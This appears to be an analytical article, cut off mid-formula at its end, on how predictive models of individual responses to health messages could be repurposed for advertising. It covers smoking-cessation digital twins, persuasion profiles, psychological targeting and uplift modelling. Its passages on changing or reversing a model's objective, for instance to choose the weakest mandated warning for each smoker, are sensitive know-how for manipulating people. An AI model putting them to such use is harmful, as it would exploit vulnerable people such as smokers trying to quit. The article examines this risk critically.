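# Dual-use risk of individual behavioural models, from public health warnings to persuasive advertising

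## What individual behavioural models are and why they have two uses

An individual behavioural model is a computer model that uses data about a person to predict how they will respond to a given message. Health researchers build these models to choose the warning or advice most likely to help a given person. Advertisers and political campaigns want the same kind of prediction for their own messages.

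Suppose a smoker is trying to quit with the help of a phone app. The app records how many cigarettes she smokes, how soon after waking she lights the first, when she last tried to stop, and how she rated a few earlier messages. When she has a craving, the app could suggest a small task to distract her or advise her to notice the craving and let it pass. A model estimates how helpful she would find each message, and the app sends the one with the higher estimate. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction step of such a system against smokers' ratings of messages, not against whether they quit.

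If a cigarette company obtained the model and her history, it could run its own advertisements through the model and send her the one with the greatest predicted appeal. It could also see from her record that she is heavily dependent and has failed to quit before, and might offer her a discount for that reason. A company selling nicotine patches could use the model and her history in the same way, probably with her doctor's approval.

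The *response function* is the learned relation between person, message and predicted response. The *objective* is the outcome that the model's user wants to raise or lower through the choice of message, such as quitting for the app or sales for the company. *Framing* means presenting the same offer or fact in different ways, for instance as years of life gained by stopping or as years lost by carrying on. A tool has *dual use* when it serves both a beneficial and a harmful aim without substantial change, and *repurposing* is the use of data or a model for an aim other than its original one. Repurposing is possible because the objective is not part of the response function. But a function that predicts how helpful a quitting message seems does not yet predict purchases, so a seller may have to query it differently or train it on different outcomes.

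Han and colleagues call their models *digital twins*, an engineering term for a virtual replica of a particular object that engineers use to test changes and foresee faults. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* (Huang, Kim and Schermer, 2022) applies the idea to patients. There, a digital twin is a data-driven, interactive model that simulates or predicts one person's health, such as a 3D model of a patient's heart on which a surgeon can plan an operation. The twins in behavioural research model much less of the person. Each is a language model that receives one real person's data and answers as that person would, with no underlying model of the body or brain.

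### Predictions for a population, a group and one person

Forecasts of behaviour can be about a whole population, a group within it or a single person, and success at one level is weak evidence of success at another.

A health ministry choosing one poster for the whole country only needs to predict how much each option will change the population's average response. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes a test in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 treatments from earlier randomised trials. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85.

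Group-level prediction estimates how groups will differ, such as young men and older women. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that works without interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time (an answer that did not change counted as half right), compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographics.

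Dual use here concerns predictions about a single person, which are the hardest to make. If a warning leads six smokers in a hundred to ring a helpline, a model can predict the 6% perfectly without predicting which six will ring. Tastes are especially hard to predict. Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, points out that a person who dislikes self-driving cars probably distrusts other technology too, but that knowing someone likes war books is little help in predicting whether they like mysteries. She doubts that language models are the right tool for predicting product preferences, though some companies already use them for this.

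Health researchers made a similar distinction before language models arrived. In *Social media interventions for precision public health*, Dunn, Mandl and Coiera (2018) separated studies that pool many people's posts, for example to map vaccine coverage, from studies that link one user's posts to a validated questionnaire or a medical record. They considered pooled studies an imprecise basis for designing messages. Population-level knowledge also has two uses, since a billboard can promote smoking or discourage it. But only the linked, individual data lets a sender identify the person a message will work on.

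### From tailored letters to persuasion profiles

Computers were already tailoring health messages in the early 1990s. In *The Effects of Computer-Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages in Family Practice Settings*, Strecher, Kreuter and colleagues (1994) asked patients in North Carolina why they might want to quit smoking, what they feared would stop them, how ready they were and how they explained earlier failures. A program then assembled a letter for each smoker from stored text segments, which could be combined into more than 55,000 versions. Four months later, 20.8% of those who received a tailored letter had stopped smoking, against 7.4% of those who received a standard one, but with only 51 smokers the difference could well have been chance. In this trial and a second one, the effect was statistically significant only among people who smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day, who numbered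 26 in the first trial and 93 in the second. The second trial compared a tailored letter with no letter, so any benefit may have come from getting a letter at all rather than from the tailoring.

The researchers wrote that program's rules by hand from psychological theory, and the program did not learn which letters worked. Current systems do learn, and *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* describes a randomised trial of one that works by text message. The protocol cites a systematic review in which tailored messages raised quitting by 17% relative to untailored ones, with a confidence interval from a 3% reduction to a 41% increase.

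An early response function that learned from each person came from work on *persuasion profiles*, which are running estimates of how well different influence strategies work on one individual. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, tried them on 1,129 users of a commercial exercise service who needed reminding to upload data from their activity monitors. The emails all made the same request but varied in strategy, for example by appealing to expert authority or to what other users were doing.

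The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a user has received a strategy *n* times and complied *k* times. With few emails the ratio *k*/*n* is unreliable, so the system blends it with the strategy's average success rate among all users, μ:

estimated probability = (*k* + *M*μ) / (*n* + *M*)

Here *M* sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose appeals to authority work 70% of the time in general, but one user has complied with 3 of 10 emails that used them. With *M* = 10, the estimate for her is (3 + 7)/20, or 50%. If she complies at the same rate for another 90 emails, it falls to about 34%, close to her own rate of 30%. To avoid settling on one strategy too early, the system can draw a random value from each strategy's range of plausible probabilities and use the strategy with the highest draw, so strategies with uncertain estimates still get tried.

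The formula does not refer to exercise, and *k* can count purchases as well as uploads. A year earlier, in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) had built persuasion profiles into an online selling system and reported higher revenues than from a version that did not adapt.

Advertising research approached individuals differently, through personality. In 2013 several teams showed that Facebook "likes" predict aspects of a user's personality. Matz and colleagues then matched Facebook advertisements to predicted personality, a method called *psychological targeting*, in a field experiment with over 3.5 million people, and found differences in what people bought. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, which recounts the experiment, notes that Matz and colleagues did not claim that every individual can be targeted successfully,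 and that they concentrated on two traits, extraversion and openness. Language models can now also write the matched advertisements. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, when an iPhone advertisement had an extraverted style, a one standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a $33 increase in willingness to pay for the phone. Everyone with the same score still gets the same advertisement, so this targeting is closer to prediction for a small group than for one person.

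### Agents built from interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) went further and gave a language model a long account of one person's life. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script by sociologists and adding its own follow-up questions. The script covered topics from the person's life story to their views on race and policing, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

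Making an agent from a transcript required no training. For each question, the software puts the entire transcript in the language model's prompt, with an instruction to imitate the person. The agent consists only of the transcript and a general-purpose model, so anyone with the transcript can recreate the agent and ask it anything.

To test the agents, Park and colleagues gave them 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and compared their answers with those of the real participants. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 85% that made the study well known, so that figure is a percentage of people's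 own consistency, not of answers predicted correctly.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27% | about 33% |
| Agent given age, gender, race and political ideology | about 58% | 71% |
| Agent given the full interview | 69% | 85% |
| The same person two weeks later | 81% | 100% |

For individual prediction, the important comparison is between the two agents. The agent built from two hours of conversation gave about 11 more correct answers in every hundred than the agent built from four demographic facts. The resemblance to Hewitt's 0.85 is a coincidence, since that figure is a correlation across average effects and doesn't measure predictions about individuals.

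Predicting survey answers is also different from predicting how people respond to a message or what they buy. When the participants played economic games for real money, the interview agents predicted their choices no better than the demographic agents did. In a revision from late 2026, Park and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The interview agents then matched 69.4% of survey answers, and adding each person's other survey answers to the prompt raised this by about three percentage points. None of the agents predicted choices in the games better than the sample average did.

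The 2024 paper opens with the question of how people might respond to new public health messages or product launches, so its authors were considering both uses from the start. The participants' consent limits the use of their data to academic research, but three of its authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour.

### An early warning from public health

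In September 2018, Dunn and colleagues published an article on social media and "precision" public health, meaning health messages fitted to the person. Six months earlier, the press had reported how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained and used Facebook data. Dunn and colleagues expected that software would soon find reasonable signals of suicidal thoughts, misuse of prescription drugs, problem gambling and vaccine refusal in people's posts. A list of likely problem gamblers is valuable to both a clinic and a betting company.

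They wrote that there was evidence that such profiling tools had "already been weaponised for political propaganda". They added that organisations not bound by universities' ethical rules could adapt new health research for commercial or political ends. They recommended caution in using the tools in preventive medicine and public health until well-designed studies showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

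The evidence behind the warning was mixed. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at swaying voters through psychological weaknesses inferred from their online behaviour, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and the company folded in 2018 as several countries investigated it. The case is decent evidence that people will repurpose research of this kind, but poor evidence that the methods worked, because the claim of success was a sales pitch. Dunn and colleagues themselves noted that only a handful of studies had predicted health behaviour for individuals.

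They also did not treat the health use as harmless by definition. They saw a big difference between sending personalised messages to people who have agreed to receive them and sending them at scale to people who do not know that anyone is trying to change their behaviour.

### How this differs from dual use in biology

The word "weaponised" comes from a field where dual use has a more precise meaning. A biologist who studies how a virus spreads may learn how to make it spread faster, and people fear that someone will use this knowledge to release a disease deliberately. International law bans biological weapons, and no ordinary business needs them. Governments can therefore list dangerous pathogens and restrict who may work with them.

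Behavioural models have no such clear line between acceptable and harmful uses, because their other use is mostly selling, which is legal and widespread. Whether selling does harm depends on the aim, the means and the person, and the smoker's case shows how each can vary while the model stays the same. The aim may be to sell her patches or cigarettes. The means can vary because the same information can be used in different ways. Strecher and colleagues identified smokers' barriers to quitting, such as fear of gaining weight, so that their letters could address them. A tobacco company could use the same information to increase that fear, or it could ignore the fear and truthfully advertise a lower price. The person also matters, because an advertisement that has little effect on an adult who does not want to quit may cause someone who quit three weeks ago to relapse.

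People disagree about where along this range persuasion becomes manipulation, but under any definition, inspecting the model will not show whether its use is harmful, because the clinic and the tobacco company could be running identical copies. Banning the model would take it from the clinic as well. The harm also differs from that of an outbreak, because it is a slightly higher chance of relapse spread over a great many people, few of whom could trace it to a particular message.

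## Predicting one person's response to a health message

To predict how a smoker will respond to a new message, a model needs a record of how people responded to earlier ones. Hamoud, Devkota and colleagues collected such a record while choosing messages for a quitting app (*Smoking cessation message testing to inform app-based interventions for young adults*, 2025). Han and colleagues reused it to test whether language models could predict people's ratings of the messages.

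### What goes into the model

The 301 participants came from a commercial market-research panel in the United States. They were 18 to 30 years old, had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and were trying to quit or planned to within a month. The researchers had prepared 124 messages, some about distracting oneself from cravings and the others about accepting them. Each participant rated ten messages picked at random, which gave 3,010 ratings, or about 24 per message.

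Participants rated each message from 1 to 5 on its content, its design, how helpful it would be in coping with a craving, and how helpful it would be in quitting or cutting down. Researchers call this kind of judgement *perceived message effectiveness* and use it as a stand-in for a message's effect on behaviour. Han and colleagues left out the design rating, which mostly concerns the accompanying picture, and predicted the other three.

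The survey also supplied 23 facts about each person. Besides age, sex, ethnicity, income and education, these covered cigarettes per day, the time between waking and the first cigarette, recent attempts to quit, friends who smoke, and motivation. A short questionnaire measured psychological flexibility, the ability to accept unpleasant thoughts and feelings while continuing to do what matters.

Han and colleagues gave the model each message as ordinary text. They also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but these did not improve accuracy. Labelling each message as distraction or acceptance helped only a little, perhaps because participants in the original survey rated the two types almost equally for help with cravings, with averages of 3.62 for distraction and 3.60 for acceptance.

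### From a profile to a predicted rating

Han and colleagues let the model use seven of each smoker's ten ratings and held back the other three for testing. To make a digital twin, they prompted a language model to simulate the participant. The prompt listed the facts about her, then the seven earlier messages with her ratings, then the new message. They instructed the model to make a prediction faithful to her past ratings and to draw on similarities between the new message and the old ones. The model returned one of the five ratings for each question, with a short explanation.

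Like Park and colleagues' interview agents, the twin needs no training. In a hybrid version, the prompt also included a rating from a random forest (a statistical method that combines many decision trees) and a warning that this rating might be wrong.

Han and colleagues compared the twins with two kinds of baseline. The first was plain prompting, in which the language model received facts about the smoker but none of her earlier ratings. Some of these prompts added a few examples of how other smokers had rated messages. The second was supervised learning, in which conventional statistical models learn from examples with known answers. The researchers trained a random forest and a logistic regression on the seven ratings per person, using only a handful of personal traits as inputs. Neither model received any information about the message, so each had to predict the same rating for all three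 of a person's test messages.

### Three ways to score the predictions

*Exact accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the person's rating on the five-point scale. The best twins reached 49% for content, 45% for coping and 49% for quitting. Plain prompting never exceeded 39%, and the supervised baselines scored between 30% and 38%.

Accuracy can flatter a model when some answers are much more common than others, and these smokers mostly chose the upper ratings. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often the model and the participants use each rating, then

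κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best twin for content had an accuracy of 49% and a kappa of 0.24, which implies chance agreement of about 33%. Its accuracy was therefore 16 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 67.

*Directional accuracy* merges the five ratings into three. The top two count as positive, the middle one as neutral and the bottom two as negative, so "somewhat helpful" is a negative rating. On this measure the best twins scored 75% for content, 66% for coping and 70% for quitting. These scores are much higher, but a model can score well on this measure by predicting mostly positive ratings. With plain prompting, the small model GPT-4o-mini had a directional accuracy of 69% for content but a kappa of 0.004, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

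Directional accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model can choose between good messages. If a smoker would find one message very helpful and another extremely helpful, both count as positive, so failing to tell them apart does not lower the model's score.

The table compares three ways of prompting one language model, Grok-4-Fast, to predict how helpful smokers would find a message for quitting. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

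| What the prompt contains | Exact accuracy | Directional accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the smoker | 28% (23–33) | 46% (41–51) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| The same, plus examples from other smokers | 32% (27–37) | 58% (52–64) | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| The smoker's facts and her own earlier ratings (twin) | 44% (38–49) | 67% (62–72) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.29) |

A person's own ratings clearly help predict their response. Across five language models and three questions, the twins' kappa was reliably above zero in all 15 cases, compared with one case for prompts with facts alone and two for prompts with other smokers' examples. The headline 49% for quitting, from the hybrid version of Grok-4-Fast, is a little high because it is the best result from several models and prompts that Han and colleagues compared on the same test ratings. The language models date from 2024 and 2025,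 and newer ones may do better. But when Park and colleagues moved their interview agents to a much newer model, accuracy on a slightly different set of survey questions hardly changed.

It is less clear what the twins learn from the earlier ratings. Accuracy was about as high with one earlier rating as with seven, though kappa varied more. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that an app could start personalising after a few questions. A less encouraging explanation is that one rating is enough to show whether someone rates messages generously. Hamoud and colleagues found large differences in how generously people rate. Men rated messages 0.33 points higher than women for help with cravings, after adjustment for other traits, and ratings were 0.22 points higher for each extra point of motivation to quit.

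Knowing that a smoker tends to give high ratings makes predictions of her ratings more accurate, but it does not help an app choose a message for her, because it raises the prediction for every message equally. A rule that repeats each person's most common earlier rating would be a useful baseline. Han and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unknown how much of the twins' advantage comes from real differences in taste.

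### Picking the top-rated messages

An app does not need to predict exact ratings if it can find the best messages. To test whether the twins could do this, Han and colleagues ranked messages by the twins' predictions, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 for each question, and looked up the ratings people had actually given them. For comparison, they also selected messages at random and by the human ratings themselves, which gives the best possible selection.

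The twins' selections had higher average ratings than the random ones on all three questions. They fell short of the best possible selection by less than half a point on the five-point scale, and the gap narrowed as the lists grew. Some narrowing is inevitable, since any two methods give the same list once it includes every message. Half a point is not trivial when the average message already scores between 3.6 and 3.9.

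A seller could do the same with advertisements by writing a hundred, predicting a rating for each and keeping the top few. But the test does not show that a twin can find the best message for one person. Each smoker had only three test messages, so a list of 25 must combine results from many smokers. The result supports using twins as a cheap substitute for a test panel, which is valuable to a clinic or a company even if choosing messages for individuals turns out not to work.

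### Training on reactions to health posters

Han and colleagues left the language model unchanged and put everything about the person in the prompt. Another approach is to *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further, in this case on many people's reactions. *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) collected reactions from just over 1,000 Americans to 37 public health posters on subjects such as smoking, vaccination and mental health.

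Participants first gave their demographic details, completed a 60-item personality questionnaire, answered four questions about how far they felt in control of their lives, and gave their opinions on five health topics. They then looked at five posters. After each poster, they used nine-point scales to rate eight emotions, including fear, guilt and hope, as well as their concern, motivation, openness and sense of the harm involved.

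Qadri and colleagues fine-tuned two models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3, to predict these ratings from the poster and the profile. They left out random parts of the profiles during training because a real sender would seldom have a complete one. Llama predicted the exact rating 17% of the time before fine-tuning and about 40% after. The share of its predictions within two points of the true rating rose from 61% to 82%, but this measure is lenient on a nine-point scale, and the random baseline scored 66%. Gemma scored 78% on the same measure before fine-tuning and gained only one or two percentage points.

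The 40% also depends on information that a sender would not have. The profiles in that test could include the person's other answers about the same poster, but a sender has to choose the poster before the person sees it. When the model received all of those answers, exact accuracy was 78%. This is unsurprising, since someone who says a poster made them worried will probably also say it made them concerned. With demographic details alone, exact accuracy was 31%. It was about 33% with personality and sense of control, and about the same with opinions given before seeing the poster.

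Another test shows that these predictions may depend little on the message. When Qadri and colleagues removed the poster and gave the trained model only a person's demographics, personality and sense of control, exact accuracy stayed at about 33%, and the share of predictions within one point rose from 60% to 65%. Removing the poster did reduce exact accuracy, from 78% to 57%, when the model also had the person's other reactions to it, but a sender would not have those. The model had learned something about how certain kinds of people answer such questions, which does not help a sender choose between two posters.

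### Training on past experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on far more people, with much less detail about each. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. In a typical experiment, people read one of several texts and then answer questions. Each training example contains a participant's demographic details, the text they read, the question and their answer. The researchers trained models on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40.

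They scored individual predictions by how far off they were:

accuracy = 1 − average of (|predicted answer − actual answer| / width of the scale)

A near miss gets most of the credit for a correct answer, so scores on this measure are high and not comparable with Han and colleagues' exact accuracy. Guessing evenly across the scale scores 61.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score of the language model Qwen2.5-14B from 72.9% to 69.5%, but it moved the overall spread of the model's answers 26% closer to that of real answers.

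A model can get better at describing a group while getting worse at predicting its members. Suppose that among people with the same demographic profile, 60% answer 6 on a seven-point scale and 40% answer 2. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's six-point range. A model that always predicts 6 is 73% accurate, though it badly misrepresents the distribution of answers. A model that predicts 6 for a random 60% of people and 2 for the rest matches the distribution exactly, but its accuracy drops to 68% because it often predicts the wrong answer for a given person.

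Kolluri and colleagues also tried a training method aimed at predicting individual answers. They paired participants who had read the same text and answered the same question differently, and trained Qwen to favour each person's own answer over the other's. This raised its accuracy to 74.0%, about one percentage point above the untrained model.

Training worked better within a single experiment. When a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B, was trained on responses to some of an experiment's texts, its accuracy in predicting individual responses to the others rose from 71.0% to 74.2%. The fit to the overall spread of answers improved by 65%, and by 71% when the training data included written reasoning. An organisation that has already tested several messages on an audience could train a model in the same way to predict responses to a new one. But the model receives only demographic information about each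 person, so it gives the same prediction for everyone who shares a profile, apart from random variation.

### Simulated users for deciding what to send and when

These models each predict a single reaction, but an app that helps people quit smoking must repeatedly decide whether to send a message and which one, and a message today can change how the smoker responds tomorrow. *Reinforcement learning* is a way to train a system to make such repeated decisions. The *state* is what the system has recorded about the user at that moment, an *action* is something the system can do, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

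*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four studies of health apps, three of them about quitting smoking. In one study, the state combines how important preparing to quit is to the user (three levels), how confident she feels (two levels) and how much she would welcome feedback from a human coach (two levels), which makes 12 possible states. The two actions are sending human feedback and not sending it. The reward is the effort she reports putting into her next preparatory activity. An app that makes this kind of choice several times a day, with "send nothing" as an option, learns when to send a message as well as what to send.

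A common training method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-term value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is the reward, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the estimated value of sending feedback to an unconfident smoker is 0.2, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. She reports effort worth 0.5 and becomes more confident, and the best action in her new state has a value of 0.4. This step is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 0.2 to 0.86, to 0.266. The updated estimate takes into account her increased confidence as well as her effort.

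Learning this way takes many attempts, and bad ones could harm real smokers. Albers and colleagues therefore asked language models to imagine a user in a given state receiving a given action, and to predict the user's effort and next state. They trained policies on 500 imagined responses per action and tested them in simulations built from real users' data. Every policy did better than both a random policy and the worst possible one, but only one model, in one study, produced a policy that matched the one learned from real data.

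The models did about as well as human volunteers who made the same predictions. Both did badly in the study closest to advertising, where the app chose between persuasive strategies. Only one language model beat simple rules of thumb in that study, and the volunteers predicted effort less well than if they had assumed that everyone makes an average effort. Between 40 and 200 real responses per action were enough to make better predictions than every language model and the volunteers. An organisation that already has many users therefore has little need for simulated users of this kind.

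Some simulations contain no real people. Chatterjee and Avazov (2026), in *Digital twin framework for personalized behavioral health optimization*, generated an artificial population whose states are scores for sleep, activity, diet, hydration, stress, and avoidance of tobacco and alcohol. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, in which stress lowers the total. The researchers chose the weights, including 3.0 for avoiding tobacco and alcohol, 2.5 for sleep and 1.0 for hydration. Q-learning did not achieve a significantly higher reward than the alternatives. Even if it had, the result would have shown only that the method can learn the behaviour that the researchers programmed into the population.

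A simulated user's state can also include beliefs. In *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of Beijing residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. As the outbreak and local rules changed, the model updated each person's perceived risk, then used it to predict precautions such as wearing a mask in a lift. The researchers compared the results with survey answers from 2020 and 2021, and accepted a match unless the two distributions differed at a significance level of 0.001. This test is lenient, and a matching distribution does not show that the model correctly predicted which people wore masks.

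### From ratings to behaviour

Health researchers want people to smoke less, but most of these models predict what people say about a message. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes, after correction for measurement error. Squaring this correlation suggests that the ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes, and attitudes do not always match behaviour. Han and colleagues cite research that links ratings to later beliefs, intentions and even quitting, but such a link can hold on average even if the message a smoker rates highest is not the one that would help her most.

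Researchers also measure perceived effectiveness in different ways. Hamoud and colleagues asked how helpful a message would be. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* uses a scale with statements such as "This message makes smoking seem unpleasant to me". A smoker might agree with that statement and still find the message unhelpful, so a model that predicts one kind of rating may not predict the other.

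Ratings are probably better for discarding weak messages than for ranking good ones. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, a warning about heart disease scored 4.06 for smoking and one about wheezing scored 4.00, a difference well within the margin of error. A message linking nicotine to memory loss scored 3.56, clearly below the heart warning, and provoked more resistance. Ratings can also be too high to distinguish anything. In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) showed 121 women a forecast of their child's risk of becoming overweight and let them consult a nutrition chatbot. The main ratings, including intention to act, averaged above 4.9 out of 5 after a single session, but the researchers did not measure whether habits changed.

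The samples add to the uncertainty. All of Han and colleagues' participants wanted to quit, so the data include no smokers who are content to smoke. Low ratings were also rare, which leaves few examples of messages that put people off. In PHORECAST's test of accuracy by demographic group, only 12 of the 7,879 responses came from people aged 65 or over. Training lowered Gemma's accuracy for non-binary participants from 89% to 58%, but this result is unreliable because it is based on only 36 responses.

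*App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial now under way that measures smoking directly. The researchers used the survey ratings to drop the 34 messages that people found least helpful and kept the other 90. For two weeks, participants report their cigarettes while the app logs their location to work out where and when each person tends to smoke. Over the next 30 days, arriving at one of those places can trigger a message. Each time, the app randomly picks a distraction, acceptance or control message, and the researchers measure the craving up to 15 minutes later. This design, a *microrandomised trial*, compares the effects of different messages on the same person.

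A control group reports its smoking but receives no messages, so the researchers can compare the groups' cigarettes per day at the end of treatment and after three and six months. By June 2025 they had enrolled 58 of a planned 160 people. The trial tests the messages but does not use Han and colleagues' twins to choose them.

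## Changing the objective from health to sales

The app in that trial picks its messages at random. An app that uses predictions also needs a rule for choosing between messages, and the usual rule is to send each person the message with the highest value. For person *x* and message *m*:

chosen message = the *m* with the highest *V*(*x*, *m*)

*V* combines a prediction with a preference. The response function supplies the probability *P* of each possible response *y*, and the sender decides how much that response is worth, *u*(*y*):

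*V*(*x*, *m*) = sum over all *y* of *P*(*y* | *x*, *m*) × *u*(*y*)

For an app that helps people quit smoking, *u* could be 1 if the smoker calls a quitline and 0 if she does not, which makes *V* the probability that she calls. Because *u* alone defines the objective, the model's user can change the objective without changing the response function.

The simplest change is to value a different outcome. A response function may predict several things about a message, such as whether the smoker will find it helpful, remember it or tap on its link, and an advertiser can value only the tap. With a digital twin, whoever writes the prompt chooses which outcomes to predict. Han and colleagues' prompt for their twins ends with a list of ratings for the language model to return, each as a named field. Anyone with the prompt could add a field for the chance that the smoker buys a certain brand of cigarettes,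 and the language model would fill it in, though the answer might not be accurate.

A sender can also weight the outcome by profit. Suppose a pharmacy predicts that a smoker has a 12% chance of buying a two-week pack of nicotine patches if it sends her one message, and a 5% chance of signing up for a six-month plan if it sends her another. If the pharmacy wants as many smokers as possible to start treatment, it sends the message about the pack. If it wants to maximize profit, and earns $10 on the pack and $60 on the plan, the same predictions give expected profits of $1.20 and $3.00, so it sends the message about the plan. The weighting changes the choice because the two products earn different amounts. If every message sold the same pack at the same price, weighting by profit would not change which message suits her best, though it could still change which customers the pharmacy contacts.

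The most troubling change is to reverse the sign of the objective. If *u* is −1 for a call to the quitline, the rule selects the warning least likely to make a smoker call. If a law required a tobacco company to send its customers a health warning but let it choose from an approved list, the company could use a public health model to find the weakest warning for each customer without ever sending a false one.

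### Why uplift requires an experiment

A high predicted probability is not the same as a large effect. A loyal customer might buy 80% of the time without an advertisement and 81% of the time with it, while someone else goes from 10% to 20%. A model that looks for likely buyers will pick the loyal customer, but the advertisement does ten times as much for sales to the other one. Uplift measures this difference:

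uplift(*x*, *m*) = E[*Y*(*m*) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

*Y*(*m*) is 1 if a person acts after receiving message *m* and 0 if not. *Y*(0) is the same outcome when the person receives no message. E is the average over everyone whose recorded characteristics *X* equal *x*.

When a sender is choosing between messages for one person, uplift and plain probability rank the messages the same way, because the baseline is the same for each message. Uplift matters when sending nothing is an option, or when the sender can contact only some people.

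Nobody can observe one person's uplift, because she either receives the message or does not. Records of past campaigns can mislead, because the senders chose who received which message. If a clinic sends its strongest warning to its heaviest smokers, few of them will quit, and a model trained on those records may wrongly estimate that the warning does harm. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the message, so recipients and non-recipients with the same characteristics differ on average only in whether they received it. The difference between their rates of action estimates the average uplift for people with those characteristics, but not the uplift for any one of them.

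The smokers' ratings lack this comparison because nobody can rate a message they did not see. A twin that predicts ratings may be able to rank messages, but it cannot estimate how many more people will act because of a message.

### A bank's savings messages

*Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2021) uses the right kind of data, from an experiment that Banorte, one of Mexico's largest banks, ran in 2019 with 3,054,438 customers. The bank sent no message to 374,893 customers chosen at random. For seven weeks, it sent each of the others one of seven messages encouraging them to save, by text and at cash machines. One message described the bank as "the safest money box", another warned of year-end expenses, and several gave a personal savings target equal to 10% of the customer's recent balance.

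Medina and Pagel used a *causal forest* to estimate uplift for different kinds of customer. An ordinary decision tree divides people into groups with similar outcomes, for example by income and then by age. A causal tree separates people who respond strongly to the messages from those who do not. It uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to measure the effect within each group, so that chance patterns in the first part are not mistaken for effects. The forest averages 2,000 such trees. The researchers started with 161 facts about each customer, including past balances, card debt and location, and kept the 52 most useful for telling customers apart.

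Across all customers, the messages raised the average balance by 0.6%, or about $6. Among the 5% of customers with the highest predicted response, the increase was 5.33%, or about $55. If both estimates are right, roughly two-fifths of the extra savings came from that 5%.

This model helps a bank decide whom to message but not what to write, because it treats the seven messages as a single treatment. The messages' effects did not differ significantly.

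Whether the ranking benefits the customer or the bank depends on what happens to the money. Banorte's checking accounts pay no interest, while its credit cards charge 35.2% on average. Medina and Pagel found that the messages raised savings by 5.67%, or about $62, among customers who had a high predicted response and were already paying card interest. These customers did not borrow more as a result, which was the paper's main question, but they did not use the money to pay off their cards either. Keeping $62 in the account for a year instead of paying down card debt costs a customer about $22 in interest.

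The customers who kept large balances while paying card interest were also the most likely to be in the top quarter for predicted response. Medina and Pagel suggest that such people keep savings and debt apart to restrain their own spending, and that if they paid off the card they might borrow on it again. If so, the messages may have helped them, and the extra savings came from spending less, with cash withdrawals down by 6%. But a bank that only wanted free deposits would contact the same customers. A bank that wanted to improve customers' overall finances could set *u* to the change in savings minus debt. It would probably also need a message about repaying the card, which none of the seven messages mentioned.

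### How much choosing for each person can add

An invented example with two smokers shows the benefit of using a model to choose the wording as well. Without a message, each has a 10% chance of calling a quitline. The loss framing describes the years of life lost to smoking, and the social framing gives the number of people like them who have quit.

| | No message | Loss framing | Social framing |
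|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of calling | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| Ben's chance of calling | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| Average | 10% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

Sending either framing to both gives an average of 16.5%. Sending Ana the social framing and Ben the loss framing gives 19.5%, so the largest possible personalisation gain is three percentage points. Getting both choices wrong gives 13.5%. If the model picks the better framing with probability *q*, then

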